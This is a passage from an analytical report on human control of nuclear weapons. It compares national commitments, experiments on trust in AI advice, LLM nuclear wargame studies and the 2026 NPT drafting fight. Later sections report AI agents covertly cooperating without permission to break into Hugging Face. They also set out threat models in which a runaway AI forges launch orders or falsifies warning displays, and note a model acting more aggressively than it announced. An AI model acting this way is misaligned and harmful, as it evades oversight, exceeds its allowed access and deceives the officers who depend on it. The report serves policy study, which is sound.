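
- **Filtered warning.** Software discards satellite and radar tracks that it classes as false, and officers assess only the rest.
- **Single recommendation.** With minutes left, software gives the president one option that no officer has checked, and the president approves it.
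- **Automatic retaliation.** Leaders switch on a system during a crisis. It sends launch orders by itself if it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with them.
- **Self-steering torpedo.** A leader orders the launch of an uncrewed nuclear torpedo at a fixed target, and it finds its own way there without radio contact.
- **Strike on NC3.** A commander approves a conventional attack in which software selects and hits the opponent's warning radars and command links.

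The verdicts below follow from the ordinary meaning of the words, and governments could dispute several of them.

| Formula | Filtered warning | Single recommendation | Automatic retaliation | Self-steering torpedo | Strike on NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima 2024; India 2026 | Outside its scope | Meets | Unclear | Meets | Outside its scope |
| Pakistan 2025 | Outside its scope | Unclear | Probably breaks | Meets | Outside its scope |
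| United States 2022; France | Unclear | Breaks | Breaks | Meets | Outside its scope |
| US defence act | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Breaks | Meets | Outside its scope |
| United States 2026 | Probably meets | Unclear | Breaks | Meets | Outside its scope |
| UK strategy 2022 | Meets | Meets | Unclear | Meets | Outside its scope |
| Russia, UN 2025 | Meets | Meets | Unclear | Unclear | Meets |
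| Russia, NPT 2026 | Meets | Unclear | Probably breaks | Meets | Outside its scope |
| China 2025 | Outside its scope | Meets | Unclear | Unclear | Meets |

When software filters sensor tracks before officers see them, the officers can catch a false alarm but not a real launch that the software has discarded. Under the 2022 American wording, if discarding a track is itself an action "critical to informing" the president, a person would have to approve every discard, which would defeat the purpose of the filter. If only the officers' final assessment is critical, the filter is acceptable. McGuire's enthusiasm for AI in early warning suggests that at least some of the people behind the policy intended the second reading.

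An AI filter's output could strongly influence a Russian decision to use nuclear weapons, because Russia's November 2024 nuclear doctrine includes data on ballistic missile launches among the conditions bearing on nuclear use. Yet Russia's submission to the UN recommends giving priority to AI in gathering and processing information for military decisions, and lists this as a way to reduce risk.

If an AI system gives the president a single recommendation, the president can still refuse it, so the case meets any wording that requires only a human decision. It violates the 2022 American and French wording because no person controlled a step that was critical to informing the president. Whether it violates the 2026 American wording is less clear, since the officers who assessed the warning might count as the human in the loop for "informing".

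Time pressure makes the refusal less likely. During the May 2025 conflict, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. In its submission, Pakistan warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and proposes a commitment against "replacing human judgment" in nuclear decisions. A president who approved an option without time to question it might not meet that commitment. Russia's UN text would allow such an approval because it bases control on whatever information is available when a person decides.

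**Automatic retaliation.** Lewis and Tertrais describe Russia's Perimetr as leaving the final order to duty officers. With those officers in place, Perimetr fits the Russian formula of 2026 and arguably the Lima sentence. The test case removes the officers, which clearly violates the American formulas, most plainly section 1638, because nobody takes any positive action to execute the launch.

Wording that requires human control over the decision does not clearly settle whether a state may use an automatic retaliation system. Leaders who switch the system on have arguably decided to retaliate if certain things happen, but they have not judged the attack that actually occurs and can't reconsider if the sensors are wrong. Such a system would be hard to reconcile with wording that requires "meaningful" control.

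Britain could not object to this launch only because it was authorised in advance, since the prime minister's letters to submarine commanders also give instructions ahead of time. The difference is that a commander reads the letter and people carry out its instructions. China's stated aim of preventing unauthorised actions does not rule out this launch either, because China's leaders would have authorised it.

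Russia's Poseidon, which President Vladimir Putin announced in 2018, is broadly a self-steering torpedo. A ballistic missile also guides itself after launch, and nobody can call it back, so steering alone does not set the torpedo apart. If a leader chose the target and a crew launched the weapon, its use meets the formulas on decisions and execution. A torpedo that could select a new target, or determine on its own whether to explode, would not meet the American and French wording, and probably not the Lima sentence either.

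But a torpedo takes far longer than a missile to reach its target, and leaders might agree to stop fighting before it arrived. In its official wording, the United States promises to keep a human in the loop for ending nuclear use as well as starting it, but a weapon out of contact could not receive the order to stop.

The formulas that cover all weapons are stricter here. In its UN submission, Russia calls for a means of intervening in a weapon's operation. That requires a link to the weapon, although Moscow could argue that a fixed target and a limited route are enough control. According to the UN report, several states want human control over nuclear weapons "and their delivery systems", but none of the nuclear-armed states' formulas mentions delivery systems by name.

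A non-nuclear strike on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) falls outside every formula limited to nuclear weapons. The Chinese white paper and the Russian UN submission do cover it, but an attack that a commander approved and could call off would satisfy both.

Parts of this case have already happened. Su and colleagues report that Ukraine's AI-guided drones damaged Russian early-warning radars, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. In May 2025, one of India's BrahMos strikes hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. The missiles reportedly used AI for guidance and target recognition. Attacks like these can leave the other side's leaders with less information and less time, or cut them off from their forces, even if the attacker keeps full human control over its own nuclear weapons. Pakistan has proposed negotiating a ban on using AI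 to target nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems or manipulate their data. The negotiations would take place in the Conference on Disarmament, which can act only by consensus.

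## Which losses of control the commitment guards against

A conventional strike on warning radars can leave a leader in full command of the nuclear arsenal but unsure whether a nuclear attack is under way. Whether that leader has "lost control" depends on what the phrase means, and people use it for at least three different problems.

One loss of control the commitment guards against is delegated launch, where a government lets a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The fully automatic "Dead Hand" that Soviet planners considered would have been an example.

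Human control can also become nominal when a person still gives the order but relies on distorted advice from software or has no time to question it. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball, the executive director of the Arms Control Association, calls this a "loss of effective human control".

AI loss of control is a broader problem that need not involve nuclear weapons or the military. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of evidence on general-purpose AI, defines it narrowly, as one or more AI systems acting outside anyone's control when people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes this definition in full.

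### How far the wording reaches

Every version of the human control commitment is a government's promise about its own weapons. The narrowest versions require a person to make the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the wider ones also require a person to be involved in informing and executing that decision. No version sets a standard for the quality of the information the person deciding receives, or covers AI systems that have no part in weapons or their command.

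The commitment requires a person to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so it rules out delegating a launch to a machine. The main doubt is whether leaders may switch on an automated launch system in advance, which several versions of the commitment do not clearly allow or forbid.

No nuclear-armed state has said that it wants a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. However, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated systems can make a nuclear threat more credible because they reduce human control. A government that wanted to frighten a rival might therefore see an advantage in giving up some control. The commitment makes doing so politically harder.

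Nominal control is harder to prevent, and the narrow versions of the commitment allow it. The wider versions help by putting officers between the sensors and the president, but they require only that those officers take part. The officers add little protection if they accept a machine's output as readily as the president would, so the value of the wider wording depends on how well they catch the machine's mistakes.

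The commitment does little to guard against losing control of AI. A government could keep all its promises about nuclear weapons while a company in the same country lost control of an AI system, because the promises do not cover that system.

### False alarms and the people who caught them

Military staff recognised the false alarms from warning systems in 1979, 1980 and 1983 before a head of state had to decide anything.

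Those people were informing a decision, so the episodes support the wider versions of the commitment. The Lima sentence would not require anyone in the position that Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer, held in 1983. A country could replace its duty officers with software that sends alarms straight to the president, and a human would still control the decision.

AI might have helped or hurt in these cases. The 1979 alarm came from a test scenario that simulated a Soviet attack. A program trained to recognise attacks from one stream of data might have classed the simulated attack as real, but one that compared it with satellite and radar readings should have found nothing to support it. Su and colleagues cite the 1983 alarm as an example of the danger of relying on immature or poorly tested systems.

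Combining data can also hide disagreements that an officer could notice on separate satellite and radar displays, because a merged display may show a single result that looks certain. Kimball quotes Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, who warned that such merging "may create false confidence" in the information that reaches leaders.

Three alarms are too few to show that people will always catch the error, and all three ended well. Payne similarly argues that long-standing nuclear restraint may be more fragile than it seems, because researchers can study only crises that ended without nuclear use.

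Outside nuclear warning, crews have made serious mistakes both by trusting machines and by distrusting them. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents with the American Patriot air-defence system that killed three people in 2003. The system's automated tracking and identification failed, and the military usually relied on the automated settings. The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

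### Experiments on trust in machine advice

The Patriot accidents are examples of automation bias. The Vincennes error is of the type researchers call algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it.

Horowitz and Kahn looked for both in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the image hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested.

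Participants with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for those with a modest amount, and 16% for those with the most. People also switched more often in the harder rounds, where they were less able to check the answer themselves. These figures include switches to both correct and wrong answers, so they measure reliance on AI rather than mistakes.

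Kahn and colleagues measured the mistakes separately. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They analyzed only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public did so 18.2% of the time, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and AI background. The researchers think West Point's training may explain the gap. But the public took the test in 2022, so the cadets may also have benefited from three more years of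 exposure to AI.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would suggest that aversion is much more common than automation bias. This figure is probably too high, because it appears to include people who kept their first answer when it already matched the AI's. The 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine test conditions included AI advice, so about 524 trials should have included it. The analysis contains 516, so it cannot have left out many trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed.

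If the 8.3% estimate applied to nuclear warning, one officer in twelve would accept a false alarm from the software. Three officers judging it independently would all accept it only about once in 1,700 cases. But officers looking at the same display see the same wrong advice, so their mistakes would tend to coincide. Adding people helps most when they have different sources of evidence.

The experiment resembles nuclear warning only loosely. The cadets were identifying aircraft in a survey, where a mistake had no consequences. The experiment tested whether people follow bad advice, but it could not test whether they miss a danger because the machine raises no alert. That is the main risk when software discards radar or satellite tracks before an officer sees them.

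A good safety record may make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Officers would therefore be more likely to stop questioning a warning system that had worked well for years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds evidence from other fields, including an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. In a medical study it also cites, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by about 6% three months after they began using it. If officers' skills declined similarly, they would be less able to take over when the software failed.

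### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Some researchers have studied the advice itself by putting large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the design of an early experiment, which Rivera and colleagues published in 2024. The researchers tested five models in a simulation with eight countries, each run by an AI agent. Over 14 simulated days, the agents chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to starting a conflict. All the models escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and the researchers found no predictable pattern. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that nuclear use was rare.

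It was much more common in Payne's experiment, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time.

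At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, which a rule simulating accidents raised to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options to make a concession or surrender.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. A leader with minutes to respond to a missile warning also faces a deadline, so a model that seemed restrained in tests without one could give much more aggressive advice. Payne notes, however, that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

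Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, found far lower rates of nuclear use. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation in a crisis. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. On the escalation questions, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. The models chose to threaten nuclear use more often, 8% to 22% of the time depending on the model.

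The results differ partly because Payne counts games, while Jensen and colleagues count individual answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or about 31 choices per game. Even a 2% chance of nuclear use per choice would lead to nuclear use in nearly half the games.

The rules may explain much of the remaining difference between the two studies. In Payne's game, the side that escalated further on a given turn usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The multiple-choice questionnaire offered no such reward. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the same model that rarely chose nuclear weapons on the questionnaire also played in the games behind the 95% figure.

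How much the answers vary may be a bigger problem for decision support than their average. On the escalation questions, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An officer who asked the same software twice might therefore get opposite recommendations. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, however, since Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also the most likely to choose nuclear use, at 1.9%.

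The models' answers also depended on the country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% of the time for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and the right advice may differ too.

Neither study compared the models with people. Jensen and colleagues cite a US-China wargame by Lamparth and colleagues in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but that game had no nuclear options. It is therefore unclear whether human players would have used fewer nuclear weapons than the models in Payne's game.

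These simulations provide little evidence about real nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Governments do not publish which models they use there, if any, or what instructions and data they give them. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the standard version, so each system would need separate testing. Payne also expected newer models to replace the tested ones quickly, as they have. No human leader received the models' advice in either study, and the experiments on automation bias tested people's reactions to simple advice about aircraft. A study of nuclear decision support would need to test people's reactions to a model's advice in a simulated crisis.

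### The case for AI in nuclear warning

The US military already considers AI useful for nuclear operations. Kimball quotes the head of Strategic Command, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they help to analyse large amounts of data. Kimball also quotes the previous commander, who claimed that advanced AI would give the United States a "decision advantage" and strengthen deterrence. Neither statement shows that AI recommends nuclear strikes.

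The main argument for AI in warning systems is that it could reduce both error and time pressure. Software can compare data from many sensors faster than people can, and Su and colleagues accept that this might give leaders more time to respond. Any extra time would have to come from faster detection or assessment. Three more minutes could matter greatly to a president who would otherwise have less than ten. The Vincennes case also shows that people under stress can ignore a machine that is right.

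But even a very accurate system would produce mostly false alarms, because real nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose sensors pick up 1,000 unclear events a year and the software mistakes one of them for an attack. If a real attack occurred once a century, there would be about 100 false alarms for every real one. Making the software ten times more accurate would cut that to ten, but ten out of every eleven alarms would still be false. Officers would still have to treat each alarm with suspicion, and they might find this harder because they would trust the better system more.

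Engineers can also reduce false alarms by making a system less sensitive, but then it is more likely to miss a real attack. According to Su and colleagues, fear of missing a fast or stealthy strike could push governments to use more AI. It is hard to know how sensitive to make the system because there is little data from real nuclear crises. An opponent could also corrupt the training data, and the operators might not notice because they cannot see how the system reaches its conclusions.

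Leaders might not use the time saved by faster processing to think. A military might instead use it to prepare more strike options or to launch earlier. Kimball argues that faster processing allows faster operations, which could leave people less able to oversee decisions and the plans behind them.

The case for using AI is strongest when the system gives officers another reason to doubt an alarm, for example by showing that a supposed missile appears on only one sensor. The case is much weaker when AI replaces an officer who would have checked the sensors independently. The Lima sentence permits both uses, but the wider versions of the commitment could be used to object to the second.

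### AI systems outside anyone's control

In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported that AI agents at OpenAI had communicated and cooperated without permission before breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the agents' internal environment as "supposedly secure".

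The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN panel of 40 experts, assessed the incident in September. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), draws the ordinary lesson that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity, and the more serious one that agents trained in today's way may develop their own goals, deliberately break safety rules and hide what they have done. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system.

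Whether the Hugging Face attack was a loss of control depends on the definition. The UN panel uses the term when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, which could include a temporary failure. The attack falls short of the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* because people did stop it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says the evidence so far is about particular capabilities that could contribute to a loss of control, and does not find that current systems can cause a full one. The UN panel does not predict a severe loss of control either, but warns that stopping this attack gives no assurance about more capable agents.

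None of the states' promises about nuclear weapons applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because a private company was running the agents and they were not part of a weapon. A government could have fully kept its commitment to human control without making the incident any less likely.

A defender of the commitment could reply that it still limits the damage a runaway AI system could do. If only people can authorise a nuclear launch, a system that escapes control can't use the most destructive weapons by itself.

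In an American missile launch, officers compare the order with a sealed card and turn keys by hand, which a system cannot do by hacking alone. This protection comes from the cards and keys, which the Lima sentence does not require. The sentence would allow a country to automate everything after the president's decision. A runaway system that could forge the president's order might then launch missiles without any human decision, even though the government had broken no promise by building the automated link.

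An AI system could also undermine human control by misleading the officers who decide whether to launch. If it controlled a warning display, it could show them an attack that was not happening and lead them to order a launch themselves. Payne's experiment gives some reason to take this seriously. In the middle and upper ranges of escalation, Claude chose a more aggressive action than it had announced at least 60% of the time. The game explicitly allowed bluffing, so this is evidence that Claude can mislead an opponent, not that it tends to deceive its own operators. Officers would be best protected against this if they could check the display against evidence that the AI system could not alter.

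Many other harms would not involve a nuclear launch order. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only computer access. A runaway military system could damage another country's warning radars with conventional weapons, and that country's leaders might respond by authorising a nuclear strike themselves.

So the reply holds for one danger, an AI system launching nuclear weapons without human help, provided that governments build the launch authorization step so that software cannot complete it. It does not show that the commitment would prevent a loss of control or contain most of its effects.

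The *Singapore Consensus* also points out that people could give up control deliberately, by choosing to release highly autonomous AI systems. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that they will not give up control of nuclear weapons in this way. Their statements do not rule this out for AI systems unrelated to weapons.

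## The commitment in the P5 process and at NPT conferences

Five of the seven governments that have promised human control over nuclear weapons belong to the NPT. They could turn their separate promises into a shared one in the P5 process, or with the treaty's other members at a review conference. They came closest at the review conference of 27 April to 22 May 2026. The conference president's draft final document included the commitment for about two weeks before he removed it.

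### The three-state paper of 2022

France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a joint paper on the subject to the NPT review conference of August 2022. The Stockholm Initiative's *Navigating the potential impact of emerging technologies on nuclear disarmament, arms control* (2025), a working paper by 14 states without nuclear weapons, summarises the three governments' promise to keep humans involved in all actions critical to informing and executing "sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. The word "sovereign" leaves each government to determine who decides and by what procedure.

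Russia and China did not join the three-state paper of August 2022. In January, the leaders of all five nuclear-weapon states had issued a joint statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races, but it did not mention AI. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. Joining the paper would have meant siding with the Western powers during open confrontation. It would also have meant taking a new position, since the State Department was still asking both countries to promise human control in May 2024.

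Russia blames the Western powers for the breakdown in cooperation. In *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Belousov (2026) told the 2026 conference that Russia had initiated the January statement and that the three Western powers were now moving away from it by risking a direct military clash between nuclear powers. Although the dispute is not about AI, it makes any new joint text harder to agree on, because Russia wants the others to honour the old one first.

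Delegations at the 2022 conference also called for more regular dialogue on emerging technologies, among the five and between them and the other NPT members. That call never became an agreed commitment. The conference failed to adopt a final document after Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, as Flatoff and Kimball (2026) recount in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

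### Talks among the five

The P5 do not seem to have agreed to a joint statement on human control before the 2026 conference. In April 2025 the Stockholm Initiative was still asking for "a joint commitment by the nuclear-weapon States", and the only precedents it welcomed were the three-state paper and the Lima statement. If a joint statement by all five had existed, the Initiative would almost certainly have cited it, because it would have been a stronger precedent than either.

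The 14 states also asked the five to use the P5 process to develop a common understanding of how emerging technologies might affect their NC3 and decision-making, and then to identify ways to reduce the risks "through a common framework". These requests suggest that the 14 states did not think the five had done this groundwork yet.

By the spring of 2026 the five were arguing about whether to hold wider arms control talks at all. The United States had proposed multilateral talks on arms control and strategic stability (conditions in which no nuclear power has a reason to strike first). On 29 April China's head of disarmament, Sun Xiaobo, told the review conference that this was an attempt to shift responsibility away from the country with the largest arsenal, and that China had "no interest" in such efforts. Belousov described relations among the nuclear-weapon states as "deplorable".

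The three Western powers repeated the proposal on 21 May, the day before the conference ended, and encouraged all five to adopt "concrete risk reduction measures". Flatoff and Kimball single out the measure on monitoring nuclear tests from the three powers' statement.

The five worked together on the conference text despite their poor relations. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five "methodically" removed specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their nuclear weapons. In the Arms Control Association's press release *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty* (2026), Kimball also accused them of "aggressive diplomatic intimidation tactics" against other members. The release gives no examples, and the association campaigns for disarmament. Neither account mentions AI among the things the five jointly opposed.

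### What non-nuclear states asked for

NPT members normally use the years between review conferences to prepare recommendations, but the three preparatory sessions before the 2026 conference produced none, according to *NPT News in Review* (2026), a newsletter from Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. In 2023 Iran, backed by Russia and Syria, prevented the chair's summary from becoming even a working paper. In 2024 Russia accepted the summary as a working paper only with a footnote stating that it did not reflect a consensus. The 2025 session adopted no recommendations either. Proposals on AI therefore reached the 2026 conference only as papers from individual states and groups, which do not commit other members.

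The most detailed of these proposals came from the Stockholm Initiative, a group of 14 states that includes Argentina, Ethiopia, Germany, Japan, Jordan, Kazakhstan, South Korea, Sweden and Switzerland. Most of the members are American allies, so the proposal did not come only from states hostile to nuclear deterrence.

The paper warned that AI in nuclear decision-making might contribute to misinterpretation because of design flaws, biased data or deliberate misuse. It also considered two dangers that a promise of human control does not address. A cyberattack could send leaders false warning signals and convince them that an attack was imminent. An anti-satellite weapon could damage early-warning and communications satellites, leaving leaders with less information in a crisis.

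The group asked the nuclear-weapon states to do four main things:

- commit, or recommit, to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons
- refrain from attacking or interfering with other states' NC3
- report regularly on the steps they were taking to reduce risks from emerging technologies
- conduct independent "fail-safe" reviews of the safety, security and reliability of their nuclear weapons and related systems, if they had not already done so

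The request not to interfere with NC3 goes well beyond anything the five have promised about human control. It would cover the strike on warning radars and command links, which most of their formulas leave out. The requested reports would also provide information that the Lima sentence does not, although each government would still choose what to disclose.

The paper is less consistent about the scope of human control. One passage refers to decisions "to use" nuclear weapons, another to decisions "that could lead to" their use, and a third to decisions on deployment as well as employment. The second wording is by far the broadest, since it would cover an officer's decision to classify a radar track as a missile. The paper does not explain whether these differences are intentional.

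They did not ask for AI to be kept out of NC3. They also wanted NPT members to explore AI's benefits, such as detecting treaty violations in satellite data, modelling ways to reduce arsenals and helping International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors spot anomalies. They acknowledged that managing new technology does not directly implement the treaty's disarmament obligation in Article VI, but argued that it could support disarmament.

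Another group, the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, gave the subject almost no attention. Its 12 members include Australia, Chile, Mexico, Nigeria, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, and four of them (Canada, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands) also belong to the Stockholm group. The Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference of the Parties* (2026) contains 97 paragraphs and mentions neither AI nor human control. Its closest reference is a proposal, in a list of possible risk-reduction measures, to minimise vulnerabilities "related to potentially disruptive new technologies and cyber capacities".

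This omission is weak evidence of indifference. The group based its recommendations largely on its earlier papers, which covered transparency, nuclear testing, fissile material, education and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Mexico, a member of the group, had sponsored resolution 80/23 on AI in NC3 only months before. But the paper shows that a group of active middle powers could write a full programme for the conference without treating AI as a priority.

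Reaching Critical Will wanted much more than either group. It argued that nuclear-armed states "must not incorporate artificial intelligence" into NC3 and must keep meaningful human control over nuclear weapons and their delivery systems. Read literally, the first demand would require the United States to switch off its Pathfinder warning software.

### The paragraph in the 2026 drafts

The conference's president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated his first draft early to leave more time for negotiation. Viet referred to four versions of the text, while Flatoff and Kimball count five. He was probably counting only the revisions, because the "zero draft" was followed by Rev.1 through Rev.4.

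The zero draft already called for human control over nuclear weapons "at all times". Many states supported this language, though several thought the draft did not do enough about AI in NC3, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) lists Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland, South Korea and the Non-Aligned Movement (a large group of mostly developing countries) among those that endorsed some version of it. Cambodia emphasised that a decision to use a nuclear weapon cannot be delegated to an automated system.

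*NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*, an unofficial comparison of the texts, shows the changes Viet made in the first two revisions. Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026) quotes the same key phrase from Rev.2 and describes what happened to it in Rev.3. The main account of Rev.4 is the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

| Draft | Human control | Risks from technology |
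|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, by the second week | "Effective maintenance" of human control over nuclear weapons at all times | Measures on the mixing of conventional and nuclear forces and on interference with command and control |
| Rev.1, 13 May | Human "control and involvement" over decisions to employ nuclear weapons; welcomes nuclear-weapon states' statements | The same two examples, now naming AI in particular |
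| Rev.2, 17 May | As in Rev.1, but "full and effective" | AI still named; both examples gone; potential benefits added |
| Rev.3, 21 May | None | "Discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" |
| Rev.4, 22 May | None | Same general reference |

Rev.1 made the paragraph much narrower by changing "nuclear weapons" to "decisions to employ nuclear weapons". The first version referred to control over the weapons "at all times", which no state with ballistic missiles could literally maintain, because the missiles cannot be recalled after launch. The new wording avoided that problem and also removed any suggestion that human control should cover how a weapon behaves after a leader has decided to use it.

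Rev.1 brought the text close to what the nuclear-weapon states had already promised. The words "control and involvement" match the French reference to the 2022 commitment, and the focus on decisions matches the Lima sentence. Viet also added a sentence welcoming the nuclear-weapon states' statements. Naming AI, by contrast, was a concession to the states that had found the zero draft too weak.

In Rev.2 he strengthened the call for human control by adding "full", but removed the two examples of other dangers, "entanglement" and interference with command and control. Entanglement arises when conventional and nuclear forces share bases, sensors or communications, so that an attack on one may look like an attack on the other. The removed examples were the part of the paragraph closest to the Stockholm group's request that states not interfere with one another's NC3.

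By then the paragraph called for less human control than France, Britain and the United States had promised in 2022, because it covered decisions but did not mention the work of informing and executing them. China had affirmed much the same principle in Lima. None of the four states would have had to change its declared policy to accept the paragraph.

The next sentence contained a new request, for "transparent and evidence-based discussions" among all NPT members aimed at agreeing measures to reduce the risks of AI and other emerging technologies. Nuclear-weapon states would have had to discuss the role of AI in their forces with governments that want them to disarm. Russia and China had objected to much more modest forms of openness. According to Reaching Critical Will, Russia had described proposals for greater transparency as an attempt to turn the review process into "a tool for oversight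 and coercion". China had argued that standardised reporting would increase the strategic superiority of some countries at the expense of others' security.

Viet removed both sentences in Rev.3, leaving a general reference to discussing emerging technologies as one item in a list of risk-reduction topics. Members could have complied by holding a seminar on cybersecurity, without discussing AI or who decides to launch a nuclear weapon.

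He was shortening the whole document at the same time, from 93 operative paragraphs to 45 and from 19 introductory paragraphs to seven, according to Elbahtimy. He also removed references to keeping nuclear forces at the lowest feasible alert level and to New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals until it expired in February. He changed a request that the nuclear-weapon states "agree to measures necessary to prevent nuclear war" to a request that they "explore voluntary measures".

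General trimming does not seem enough to explain the paragraph's removal, because a call for human control would have taken only one short sentence. Viet kept the discussion of emerging technologies but dropped the principle that many delegations had wanted as its basis.

The document's form may also have mattered. Elbahtimy notes that the earlier drafts resembled a declaration of principles, whereas the operative part of Rev.3 began "States parties to the Treaty decide to". A government that could tolerate the conference "calling for" human control might be more reluctant to join a decision about it.

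### Who opposed the paragraph

InDepthNews reports that Russia alone had opposed the AI language in earlier drafts and that the final text omitted it. Sethi and Samudra also name Russia as the objector and report that it considered the reference "unnecessary".

The drafts are consistent with this account but cannot confirm it, because they show what Viet changed but not who asked for the changes. The daily reports from observers do not settle the question either. NPT News in Review's *The Arts of Transparency and Compromise* (2026) explains that Viet opened the discussion of Rev.2 to observers and civil society on Monday 18 May to try to make the final week more transparent than at earlier conferences. Delegations went slowly through the text paragraph by paragraph, and the human control paragraph was number 59 in the operative part. Elbahtimy reports that the plenary sessions had closed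 to the public before Rev.3 appeared on Thursday, so outsiders could not follow the last negotiations on the human control paragraph.

At the start of that week, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026), Russia objected to calling the treaty the cornerstone of a "disarmament" regime, and China supported the Russian amendment. The Chinese delegate, who was still waiting for instructions from Beijing, thought agreement would require everyone to "make deletions from the new text". His remark suggests that China would not have fought to keep the human control paragraph, but he was speaking about the draft in general, so it does not show that China wanted the paragraph removed.

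The United States also was evidently willing to accept a joint document that did not promise a human in the loop, although its own national report to the conference did. After the conference failed, the US delegate told the meeting that the country had been "prepared to join" a consensus on Rev.4, which contained nothing on human control.

Russia may have been the only state to object openly, although both accounts are second-hand. This does not show that the other four wanted the paragraph, because a state that shared Russia's objection could have stayed silent and let Russia take the blame.

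Sethi and Samudra do not attribute the deletion to Russia alone. They note that Mexico's General Assembly resolution had pressed nuclear-armed states to maintain human control over NC3 only the previous autumn. They read the refusal to accept even softer wording a few months later as a sign that nuclear-armed states want to keep the question open as a "bargaining chip". This goes further than the evidence. The United States and China had already affirmed the principle without getting any published concession for it, which reduces its value in a future bargain. Governments might still hope to trade the details, such as definitions or exchanges of information about NC3.

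### Russia's reasons

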